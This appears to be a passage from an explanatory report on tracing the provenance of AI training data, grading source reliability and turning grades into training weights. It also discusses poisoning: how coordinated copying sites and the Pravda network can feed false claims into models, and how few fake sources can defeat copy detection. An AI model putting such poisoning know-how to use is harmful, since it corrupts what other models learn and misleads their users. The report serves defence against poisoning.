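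The links let a developer trace a model or dataset back to its sources. A fine-tuned model's manifest points to the original model and to the fine-tuning data, and a training set's manifest can point to the larger dataset it came from. A signature alone can't prove when it was made, because the signer can backdate it, so VAMP also enters the manifests, or their hashes, in a public ledger that preserves the order in which they arrived.

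The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a provenance standard for photographs and video, has adapted the same approach. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends a signed record, called a Content Credential, for each training set. When a dataset has many files, one top-level credential can list the address and hash of each. Text datasets usually have no room for a credential inside the file, so the publisher stores it in a separate file. C2PA also suggests separate credentials for the training and testing portions of the data, since an attacker could poison a model by changing how the data is split or the order in which it is fed to the model.

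None of VAMP's main fields records how reliable the source has been. A developer could add a grade, but it would be better to keep grades in a separate file that refers to each document by its hash. The developer could then update a source's letter grade as its record changes without altering the facts in a signed manifest, which should stay fixed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature and a matching hash show that the data has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. They don't show that the data was true or harmless when it was signed. If the pharmacist typed the wrong dose, it will still pass every later signature and hash check. In the calculation above, perfect hashing would raise each 0.99 to 1 but leave the pharmacist's 0.95 unchanged.

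Stokes and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that authentication "ensures the trustworthiness of the final prediction results". It protects against tampering by outsiders on the way to the model. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages under their own name can sign them like anyone else, and the signatures will be valid. (A signature does at least connect all those pages to one key, which makes it easier to remove them together.)

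The protection a signature gives also depends on who signed. A dataset publisher usually signs a collection of other people's pages, and that signature covers only what happened after the publisher collected them. If a domain changed hands a week before the crawl, the publisher will hash and sign the new owner's content as though it were genuine. To protect a page from the start, its original author, such as a pharmacist or clinic, would have to sign it, and most web pages have no such signature.

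Hash checks also reject harmless changes along with malicious ones. If a website resizes its pictures, every hash changes. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's images with those at the same addresses about five months after its release and found that some 175 million of roughly 400 million had changed noticeably. None of the changes they examined looked malicious, yet a strict check would have discarded all the changed images. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture looks the same, would keep more of them, but an attacker can construct a different picture that passes the check. The safest solution is to distribute the data itself along with its hashes, where the law and the storage budget allow.

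The publishers of six of the ten datasets in the original study responded to the warning by adding integrity checks, and Carlini and colleagues supplied code that lets the most popular download tool perform them. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study came without hashes. Two old face datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all the tools people used to download them didn't check the hashes.

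For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended taking articles in a random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to undo the bad ones. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*. They described both attacks and advised developers to track provenance, verify hashes and use digital signatures.

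### How complete the records are

Outsiders can see only the records that publishers and developers release, and those have large gaps. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. Licences are among the simpler facts about a dataset and have legal consequences, so records of authorship and editing are unlikely to be better. In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains and found that site owners had quickly tightened their rules on crawling. Because these rules change, a crawler also needs to record which ones applied on the day it visited.

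The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, identify their web crawlers and the period of collection, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

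The list of domains would help anyone grading sources, because it would show where most of the crawled text came from. The rest of the template is less useful for grading. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it doesn't require hashes, a list of individual documents or exact proportions. A developer reports the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A developer that licenses data from copyright holders need only disclose that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. The public therefore learns very little about licensed collections, which probably have some of the best private records.

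Compliance has been slow. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for the summaries. By January 2026 they had found only four summaries to test, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 93 per cent for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33 per cent. Microsoft had answered a question about whether the model learned from public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

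Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached in August 2026, but they left out much of what a grader would need. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without saying which of its dated versions they used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them.

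The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, now includes 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. Of the 64 graded summaries, 15 earned an A or a B for transparency, most of them from small or publicly funded developers. No model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above a C+. Unlike the Admiralty Code's letters, these grades describe how well a developer has documented its data, so an honest and complete list of unreliable sources could earn an A.

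The EU can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. If they can no longer find the information, they must say so and justify the gap.

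California has required similar but even less detailed summaries since January 2026. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data, as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

Orr argues that longer lists would not solve the problem, because a list of contents doesn't show why a developer chose them. The same objection applies to grades. If a dataset publisher removes a domain, later users need to know whether the reason was bad spelling, a copyright complaint or a history of false claims, because only a history of false claims should affect the domain's letter grade.

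Developers may keep much better records than they publish, and a company can grade its own data without publishing the grades. But most developers also use datasets that other people compiled, and for those they depend on whatever the compilers wrote down.

### Text written by models

When a model generates training data, the source is the model together with the instructions it received. If a developer gives a model the pharmacist's page and asks for fifty questions and answers based on it, the pharmacist is still the source of the doses, and the model is a relay that may have garbled them. If the developer asks for fifty questions and answers about painkillers without supplying a page, the model becomes the source of the doses. It learned them from its own training data, but usually nobody can trace them to a specific document.

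The instructions matter because the same model can produce reliable or unreliable text on request. A developer building a multiple-choice test might ask for plausible wrong answers. If those answers end up in another dataset without the request that produced them, they look like unintended errors or like facts. A useful record would include the exact version of the model, the full instructions, any documents supplied with them, the date, and whether a person or program checked the result. The developer should also keep the output or its hash, because the same request will often produce different text the next time.

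C2PA's credentials can record most of this. The credential for generated text can link to the credential of the model that wrote it and include the prompt, though neither is compulsory. Under the EU's template, developers name the models that generated the data and link to those models' own summaries where these exist, but they don't have to provide the prompts. The template also exempts the use of models to clean or enrich data. That is reasonable for a program that adds labels, but a model that tidies the pharmacist's prose could change a dose, so a developer should record that step too.

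Recording which models learned from other models' output also helps with corroboration. Two models from different companies may give the same wrong dose because both learned from the output of a third. Without a record of that link, their agreement looks like independent support. The record would also show which items to suspect if someone later discovered that the third model was poisoned.

These records exist only if the person generating the text chooses to keep them. A website owner can publish a thousand model-written articles under invented names, and a crawler will save them with an address, a date and a false author. Signing the pages would prove only that they came from that website. Unless the developer can identify the writer some other way, the accurate entry for the author is "unknown", with a grade of F.

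## Estimating the reliability of a source and the truth of an item

After tracing a document to its source, a developer still has to grade the source on its record. An intelligence officer reads the record and chooses a word such as "usually". A program can instead calculate a number from counts in the record, which avoids disagreements over what "usually" means.

### Scoring a source against known answers

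Suppose a developer has checked n items from a website and found k of them correct. The obvious estimate of the site's accuracy is k/n, but that gives a perfect score to a site with one correct item. A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any checking. The estimate then becomes

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

as though every site began with one right answer and one wrong one. The prior also yields a range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true accuracy.

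| Record | Estimated accuracy | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 correct | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 18 of 20 correct | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 2 of 20 correct | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Nothing checked | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

The top two sites were both right nine times out of ten, but the developer can be much surer about the one with the longer record. In the bottom two rows, the site with 2 correct items corresponds to grade E because it is almost certainly unreliable, and the unchecked site corresponds to grade F because it could have almost any level of reliability.

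The estimate alone can hide this difference. An unchecked site and a site that got 100 of 200 items right both score 0.50, but the second site's range is only 0.43 to 0.57. One more correct answer would raise the unchecked site to 0.67 and leave the other at 0.50. A developer should therefore store the counts k and n and calculate the estimate when they need it.

The uniform prior is optional and often pessimistic. A developer who has checked hundreds of medical sites and found them about 80 per cent accurate could start a new one with eight imaginary right answers and two imaginary wrong ones. Its estimated reliability would begin at 0.80, and a few real mistakes would soon lower it.

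Estimating a source's accuracy requires questions with known answers. Companies that employ annotators often include examples they have already labelled among the annotators' tasks. For websites, a developer can compare factual claims with a reference work. Both methods measure accuracy only on questions that are easy to check. A health site may copy every standard dose correctly from a handbook and still be wrong about a drug that came out last month.

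### A separate record for each subject

As with the port clerk, a single score can hide a source's weakness in one subject. If the site with 180 correct items out of 200 got 118 of 120 right on chemistry and 62 of 80 on nutrition, its estimated reliability is 0.98 for chemistry and 0.77 for nutrition.

Dividing the record too finely leaves too few items in each part for a precise estimate. With forty subjects and five checked items in each, a perfect five out of five gives an estimate of 0.86, but the range runs from 0.54 to almost 1. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a compromise tried at Google. The program can keep a separate score for each kind of fact, such as dates of birth, on each page. If a page has fewer than five facts of that kind, the program pools them with the same kind of fact from the rest of the website. If there are still too few,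 it pools everything on the site.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Most training data has no answer key. The standard method for estimating reliability without one comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable. They needed the true answers to score the observers, but they also needed to know how accurate the observers were to work out the likeliest answers. So they guessed one, used it to estimate the other, and repeated the process until the estimates stopped changing.

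In an invented example, three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cal, label ten comments as harmful or harmless. All three agree on six comments, Cal alone disagrees on three, and Ana alone disagrees on one.

The initial assumptions are that each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, that annotators make their mistakes independently, and that either label is equally likely before any votes are counted. Each vote for a label then multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If two of three annotators choose a label, its odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If all three agree, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

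The next step uses those probabilities to score the annotators. Ana's accuracy is the average probability that Ana's ten labels are right: six at 0.98, three at 0.80 and one at 0.20, which comes to 0.85. The labels are then recalculated with the new accuracies, and the two steps repeat.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority label where Cal dissents | Majority label where Ana dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
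| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| After two rounds | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The annotators' columns correspond to the letter in the Admiralty Code, and the labels' columns correspond to the digit. The procedure computes both using only the pattern of agreement. It also gives less weight to Cal's lone dissent than to Ana's.

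If the rounds continue, Ben's estimated accuracy rises to 1, because Ben was in the majority every time. Ten comments are too few to justify that much confidence. Adding the imaginary right and wrong answers from the uniform prior would keep the estimate below 1.

The full method estimates a table for each annotator, giving the probability that they assign each possible label for each true label, according to *DawidSkene*, part of the software documentation of the crowdsourcing company Toloka. This helps when an annotator makes one kind of error more often than another. Suppose an annotator flags 98 per cent of harmful comments but also 30 per cent of harmless ones. A "harmful" label from this annotator raises the odds that a comment is harmful only about threefold (0.98/0.30), while a "harmless" label raises the odds that it is harmless 35-fold (0.70/0.02).

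Dawid and Skene called the calculation a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that best fit the data. Those estimates can still be badly wrong if most annotators share a misconception, because those annotators will agree with one another, earn high scores and outvote anyone who knows better.

### Google's scores for 5.6 million websites

*Knowledge-Based Trust* applies the same idea to the web. Google's software had extracted 2.8 billion simple three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. A site's accuracy is the probability that a fact it states is correct, so covering few facts doesn't lower its score.

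The extraction software was a much bigger source of error than the websites were. A program looking for phrases like "the president of" a country might mistake a company's president for a head of state. Dong and colleagues therefore graded their sixteen extraction programs along with the sites. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate whether each page really contains the fact that the programs found there.
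2. Estimate which value of each fact is true, giving more say to accurate sites.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability that its facts are true.
4. Update the scores of the extraction programs.

By default, the program starts every site at 0.8. It gave better results when it started from each site's agreement with Freebase, a large public database of facts.

One of their examples has four pages that give Obama's nationality as the USA and two that give Kenya. Let each page be right 60 per cent of the time, and let there be ten possible wrong answers. A page with accuracy A then multiplies the odds of the value it gives by

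10A / (1 − A),

which here is 15. The USA scores 15⁴, or 50,625, and Kenya scores 15², or 225. The nine wrong answers that nobody gave score 1 each. The probability of the USA is therefore 50,625 out of 50,859, or 0.995.

That is a surprisingly strong conclusion from six mediocre pages. If only one wrong answer had been possible, the same votes would have given 0.69. Agreement counts for more when many wrong answers are possible, because people who make independent mistakes seldom make the same one. But real mistakes tend to be shared. "Kenya" was a popular rumour, and the pages that repeated it had hardly reached it independently.

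The team could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had at least five facts the software had probably extracted correctly. Their collection contained 26 million websites, so nearly four fifths would still have been graded F. Slightly more than half of the scored sites got above 0.8.

To check the results, they sampled 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and looked at ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly states that the films are in Hindi. None failed because its facts were false. The check covered only high-scoring sites, so it doesn't show how many good sites got low scores.

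The scores had little to do with popularity. Of the 85 trustworthy sites, only 20 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. A developer who used links or traffic to estimate reliability would have rated the gossip sites far too highly.

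The method has two limits that matter for training data. The researchers tested their results largely against Freebase and usually counted a page as wrong when it contradicted Freebase, so a specialist site that corrected a Freebase error would have received a lower score. The method also can grade only pages that contain simple facts about named things, which excludes most essays, computer code and conversation.

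### Copied corroboration

All these calculations multiply the odds once for each source, which is right only if the sources reached their answers separately. Suppose five websites, each right 70 per cent of the time, all report that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. With an even prior and independent sites, the probability that the claim is true is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99.

If four of the sites copied the fifth, there is only one report, and the probability that the item is true is 0.70. The chance of error rises from about 1 in 70 to 3 in 10, though the five pages look the same in both cases. Under the Admiralty Code, the item's rating would drop from 1 to 2.

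Intelligence services create this problem for themselves when they protect their sources. Suppose the port clerk sells the story of the guarded crates to two allied services. Each gives the clerk a different code name and passes the report to a third service. Analysts there see reports from two agencies, apparently based on two informants, and may well grade the story as confirmed. Somebody with access to both agencies' files would have to compare the informants' real names to find the mistake.

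It takes only a few careless editors to make a false story on the web look as if many sources confirm it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the false news of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, both of which spread from source to source.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

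If the copies carry no record of where they came from, a developer can look for shared errors. If two students both write that Lyon is the capital of France, one may have copied from the other, whereas if both write Paris, they have probably both learned some geography.

In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a formula. They compared two sources on every question that both had answered and asked how much each result should change the odds that one had copied the other. In their main test they assumed that sources make mistakes 20 per cent of the time, that copiers copy 80 per cent of their answers, and that each question has 100 possible wrong answers. With those settings:

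| Two sources give | Odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | Multiply by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | Multiply by about 400 |
| Different answers | Divide by 5 |

They also assumed a 20 per cent chance of copying (odds of 0.25) before looking at any answers. Suppose two sites agree on ten questions and differ on two. The probability of copying is about 6 per cent if all ten shared answers are true, and about 95 per cent if one of them is false.

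This test requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied from which. The program again alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. In one of their examples, five websites list the employers of five database researchers. One site has every employer right, while two others have copied a site with several mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. The program at first assigns a probability of 0.99 to copying among the sites that did copy, but it also assigns 0.87 to copying between two independent sites that share three answers. After it first estimates which answers are true, the probability for those two sites falls to 0.18, because they share only true answers. The program then gets four researchers right, and all five once it also takes each site's accuracy into account.

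The program can count a fraction of a suspected copier's vote, since the copier may have added something of its own. If three sites agree, each pair has a 40 per cent chance of a copying link, and copiers copy 80 per cent of their answers, then the three sites count as about 2.1 votes. If each site is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that their shared answer is true is 0.86, compared with 0.93 for three independent sites.

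Dong and colleagues tested their methods on lists of authors from 877 online bookstores, using 100 books whose covers they could check.

| Method | Books correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79 |
| Discounting copies | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, and treating similar lists as partial agreement | 89 |

Discounting copies helped more than measuring accuracy did. In simulations with a lot of copying, measuring accuracy while ignoring the copying did worse than a simple vote, because copiers agree with one another and so appear accurate. The most copied stores were not especially accurate either, and a vote among the top ten got only 58 per cent of the books right.

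Anyone who knows how the method works can easily defeat it. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 false sources couldn't change a single answer if they copied everything from one another, but six could if they copied half of their answers and made up the rest at random. Four were enough when the false sources copied most of their answers from a source that was right about everything else, a tactic that matters for deliberate poisoning.

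Copy detection is also hard to scale because it compares sources in pairs. The bookstores formed about 385,000 pairs, but the 26 million websites in Google's collection would form more than 300 trillion. In 2015, *Knowledge-Based Trust* still listed copy detection for billions of web sources as unfinished work. The formula also needs short answers that a program can compare, which another program must first extract from most web text. A developer who keeps good provenance records could skip much of this work.

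### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, is the best-known case of copied corroboration that is, or may be, aimed at AI. Many of the sites have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they publish no original material, only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An analyst who traced the stories would therefore find far fewer sources than software that counts each domain as one.

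NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, brought the network to wide attention. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 per cent of the time. It concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots, a tactic others call "grooming". According to the technology news site The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked them in nearly half of their answers.

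Later researchers got much lower figures. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to broad questions too, and instead blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for not publishing the full set.

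A far larger test supports the same conclusion. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

But the rate is high in data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on such subjects. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, often with a warning. About a fifth of Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's presented such a claim as true.

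These results are compatible. Most people rarely ask about an obscure village that Russia says it has captured, and those who do are likely to get the Russian version. The dispute over motive is harder to settle, partly because the two explanations don't exclude each other and partly because the frequency of false answers doesn't show what the network's owners intended. A propagandist can look for a void and fill it, or invent an event that nobody else will cover because it never happened. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

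These studies also provide little evidence about training data. The chatbots could search the web, so they may have found the Pravda stories while answering. In GDI's test, blocking 191 known sites removed them almost completely from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims barely changed (10 and 13 out of 34). Claude may have found the claims on sites that weren't on the list, or it may have already learned them, but the sample is too small to tell.

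For grading, it matters more that sites copy a source than why they do it. If a training set includes 150 sites that relay one government's statements, a developer should count them as one source. In a data void, no independent source supports or contradicts those statements, so a program that counted copies as confirmation would give its highest credibility ratings to claims that nobody had checked.

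### Should the two grades stay independent?

NATO's rule is that analysts should judge the source and the information separately. Every method in this section that works without known answers breaks this rule. These methods raise a source's score because its items look true, then raise the items' scores because the source looks reliable.

Many philosophers and psychologists would defend letting judgments of a source and its message affect each other. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that in Bayes' theorem the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine by something closer to multiplication than addition, so the effect of each depends on the other. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) adds that the message is itself evidence about the source.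 If someone insists that the Earth is flat, a listener can infer something about their reliability without checking their record.

A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann makes this precise. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable and h the probability that the claim is true before anyone reports it. After the source asserts the claim, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

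rh / (rh + (1 − r)/2).

Suppose the source's reliability, r, is 0.60. If it makes a plausible claim, with a prior probability h of 0.90, its reliability rises to 0.73 and the claim's probability rises to 0.97. If it makes a surprising claim, with h = 0.05, its reliability falls to 0.13 and the claim's probability rises only to 0.17. Any claim that the listener thought less likely than not lowers the source's estimated reliability.

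People seem to reason roughly like this. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants read claims such as "one of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed to a nurse or a drug addict. They trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, and a claim influenced them more when it came from a source they trusted.

The Bayesian account is right about what a reader should finally believe, but a system that applies it carelessly will underrate sources that report surprising truths. Suppose the claim with h = 0.05 turns out to be correct. The source's reliability should then be 0.75, above the original 0.60, because it was right when a coin-tosser might have been wrong. A developer can make that correction only if they kept the original 0.60 and the claim itself. If they kept only the revised score of 0.13, they would update from that and reach 0.23.

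NATO's rule makes more sense as a rule for keeping records. The letter should come from the source's other items, and the digit from evidence that doesn't depend on the source. A program can then combine the two using Bayes' theorem, and recombine them when either changes. This also avoids the officers' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

The automatic methods can make the same mistake. Google's software could find only one fact on each of more than a billion pages. If a program graded such a page from its own content alone, the page's accuracy would be the estimated probability of that one fact, so the letter would only repeat the digit. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving each item out of the source score used to help judge it. A page with one item then has no record, so the correct letter is F.

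### Ready-made ratings

Several organisations already rate news sites, so a developer may be able to build on their ratings. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally agreed well about which sites were better, and combined them into a single score for each of 11,520 domains. Agreement on the order doesn't show that a site scoring 0.8 is right 80 per cent of the time. The ratings also cover a tiny part of the web, and news is only one kind of training data.

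A language model could rate many more sites cheaply. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models agreed closely with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with human experts, at 0.50. The agreement among models looks like another case of copied corroboration. They probably learned from much of the same text, so nine matching ratings are worth much less than nine separate opinions. Smaller models were more likely to give a wrong rating, while larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, which is the right response to a source that deserves an F.

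Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They rate each as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, with a harsher category for sources that editors should hardly ever use. A grading scheme could borrow two features of this list. First, some outlets have separate entries for different subjects. Fox News's coverage of politics and science, for example, has a different rating from its other news. Second, the editors link each rating to the discussions behind it, so readers can see the reasons and dispute them. The editors also warn against judging a source's quality by its absence from the list.

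The main objection to all such ratings is that they are politically biased. In the United States, raters tend to give conservative outlets lower marks, and conservatives argue that the raters are mostly liberals who mistake disagreement for error. Yang and Menczer found some evidence of such bias when the raters are models. The ratings from all nine models favoured liberal outlets by default, and shifted strongly when the researchers told the models to answer as a supporter of one party.

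Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Bias among fact-checkers therefore can't easily explain the overall ranking, although it could still affect individual outlets. But the public's ratings got worse when the researchers left out people who had never heard of a site, which suggests that the public did well partly by distrusting unfamiliar names. Distrusting unfamiliar names works for a list of well-known newspapers and hoax sites, but it would be unfair to an obscure local clinic.

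A developer can also answer the objection by grading outlets on facts that both sides accept, such as dates, vote totals and the wording of court rulings. The developer would record political slant separately, if at all, because a slanted outlet can report events accurately while being selective about which ones it covers. Accuracy on these facts doesn't show how an outlet handles disputed ones, so the developer would still have to choose whose judgement to trust on those, and should record that choice beside the grade.

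## Turning grades into filters and training weights

A training program can't use a grade such as B2 directly. Once a developer has graded a training set, somebody has to decide, for each grade, whether to use the documents and how much influence to give them.

### Excluding, sampling and scaling

A developer can exclude low-graded documents, show them to the model less often, or show them as often as the rest but reduce their effect. Each method changes the weights in the weighted total of losses that training reduces. Divided by the sum of the weights, that total is

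L(θ) = (w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here θ stands for the numbers that make up the model, n is the number of documents, and ℓᵢ and wᵢ are the loss and training weight of document i. Dividing by the total weight makes L an average, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

With scaling, the program processes every document and multiplies each document's loss by its weight, wᵢ. With sampling, it picks document i with probability wᵢ divided by the total weight and uses that document's full loss. The table compares excluding 1,000 doubtful documents with giving each of them a weight of 0.1 and every other document a weight of 1.

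| Method | What the model gets | Computing cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding | Nothing | None | A wrong grade loses the document entirely |
| Sampling | About 100 of the documents in each pass | A tenth | Chance decides which documents the model gets |
| Scaling | All 1,000, each with a tenth of the usual effect | Full | Most of the computing achieves little |

Sampling and scaling have the same effect on average, but scaling can be much less stable, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. In one of their examples, a group that should make up 60 per cent of the data makes up only 10 per cent, so scaling gives each of its items a weight of 6. These items seldom come up in training, but each one causes a step six times the normal size. Even when training started close to the best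 solution, it moved away after a few steps with scaling but stayed there with sampling. A developer who wants a few trusted sources to count heavily is therefore usually better off repeating their documents than multiplying their loss.

The effect of scaling the loss can also fade. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that loss weights matter early in training but lose their effect over repeated passes if the network can separate the training examples correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. This is probably a bigger problem in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A large model may go through a small fine-tuning set several times, but in pretraining it makes few passes over far more text than it can fit perfectly.

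### What low weights cost

Giving documents a low weight throws away some of what they could have taught the model. Statisticians measure a similar loss in surveys. If every answer in a survey has the same random error, with variance σ², then a weighted average of the answers has variance

σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)².

An ordinary average of N answers has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be just as precise, called the effective sample size:

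N = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If a developer gives 1,000 documents a weight of 1 and 9,000 a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to 1,900 and their squares to 1,090. The effective sample size, N, is then 1,900²/1,090, or about 3,300. The 10,000 documents carry only as much statistical information as about 3,300 equally weighted ones would.

| Weight of the 9,000 low-graded documents | Effective number of documents | Their share of the total weight |
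|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 1,190 | 8% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

As the last column shows, low-graded documents with a weight of 0.1 still have nearly half the total influence, because there are nine times as many of them as good ones. Reducing their share to 8 per cent requires a weight of 0.01, which loses almost as much information as deleting them.

The formula is only a rough guide for language models because it treats documents as independent, equally noisy measurements of one quantity. Real documents share copied text, and a model learns many things from each one.

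### Why a letter is not a weight

The Admiralty Code ranks A above B but doesn't specify by how much. To get a weight, the developer has to choose a probability for each letter and then a rule for turning probabilities into weights.

One case has an exact rule. Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question independently, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each source has a known probability p of being right. The best decision comes from a weighted vote in which each source's weight is

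log(p / (1 − p)).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). It follows from the odds calculations in the previous section, where each source multiplied the odds by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

A source that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85. The 90 per cent source outweighs two 70 per cent sources that disagree with it, but not three. A source that is right half the time gets 0 because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. A source that is right only 10 per cent of the time gets −2.20 and is exactly as useful as the 90 per cent source because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes, one can reverse the answers of an expert who is consistently wrong.

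A source's weight depends heavily on the probability assigned to its grade. Among Samet's captains, estimates for a B ranged from 55 to 90 per cent. The two extremes give weights of 0.20 and 2.20, so one captain would count a B source eleven times as heavily as another.

The rule also needs care when the record is short. A source with one right answer out of one has an observed accuracy of 100 per cent, so the formula gives it an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for short records, the observed accuracy minus one half, but this gives 0.5 both to a source with one right answer out of one and to a source with 100 out of 100. Using the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2) from the previous section in the formula gives them weights of 0.69 and 4.62.

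None of this carries over directly to training a language model. One reason is that a vote picks one answer and discards the other, while a language model learns the proportions. Suppose 70 per cent of the weight is on pages that give a drug's dose as 500 mg, and the rest is on pages that give it as 50 mg. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 500 mg and 0.3 to 50 mg. If 50 mg is wrong, a vote would discard it, but the model would still give it in three answers out of ten.

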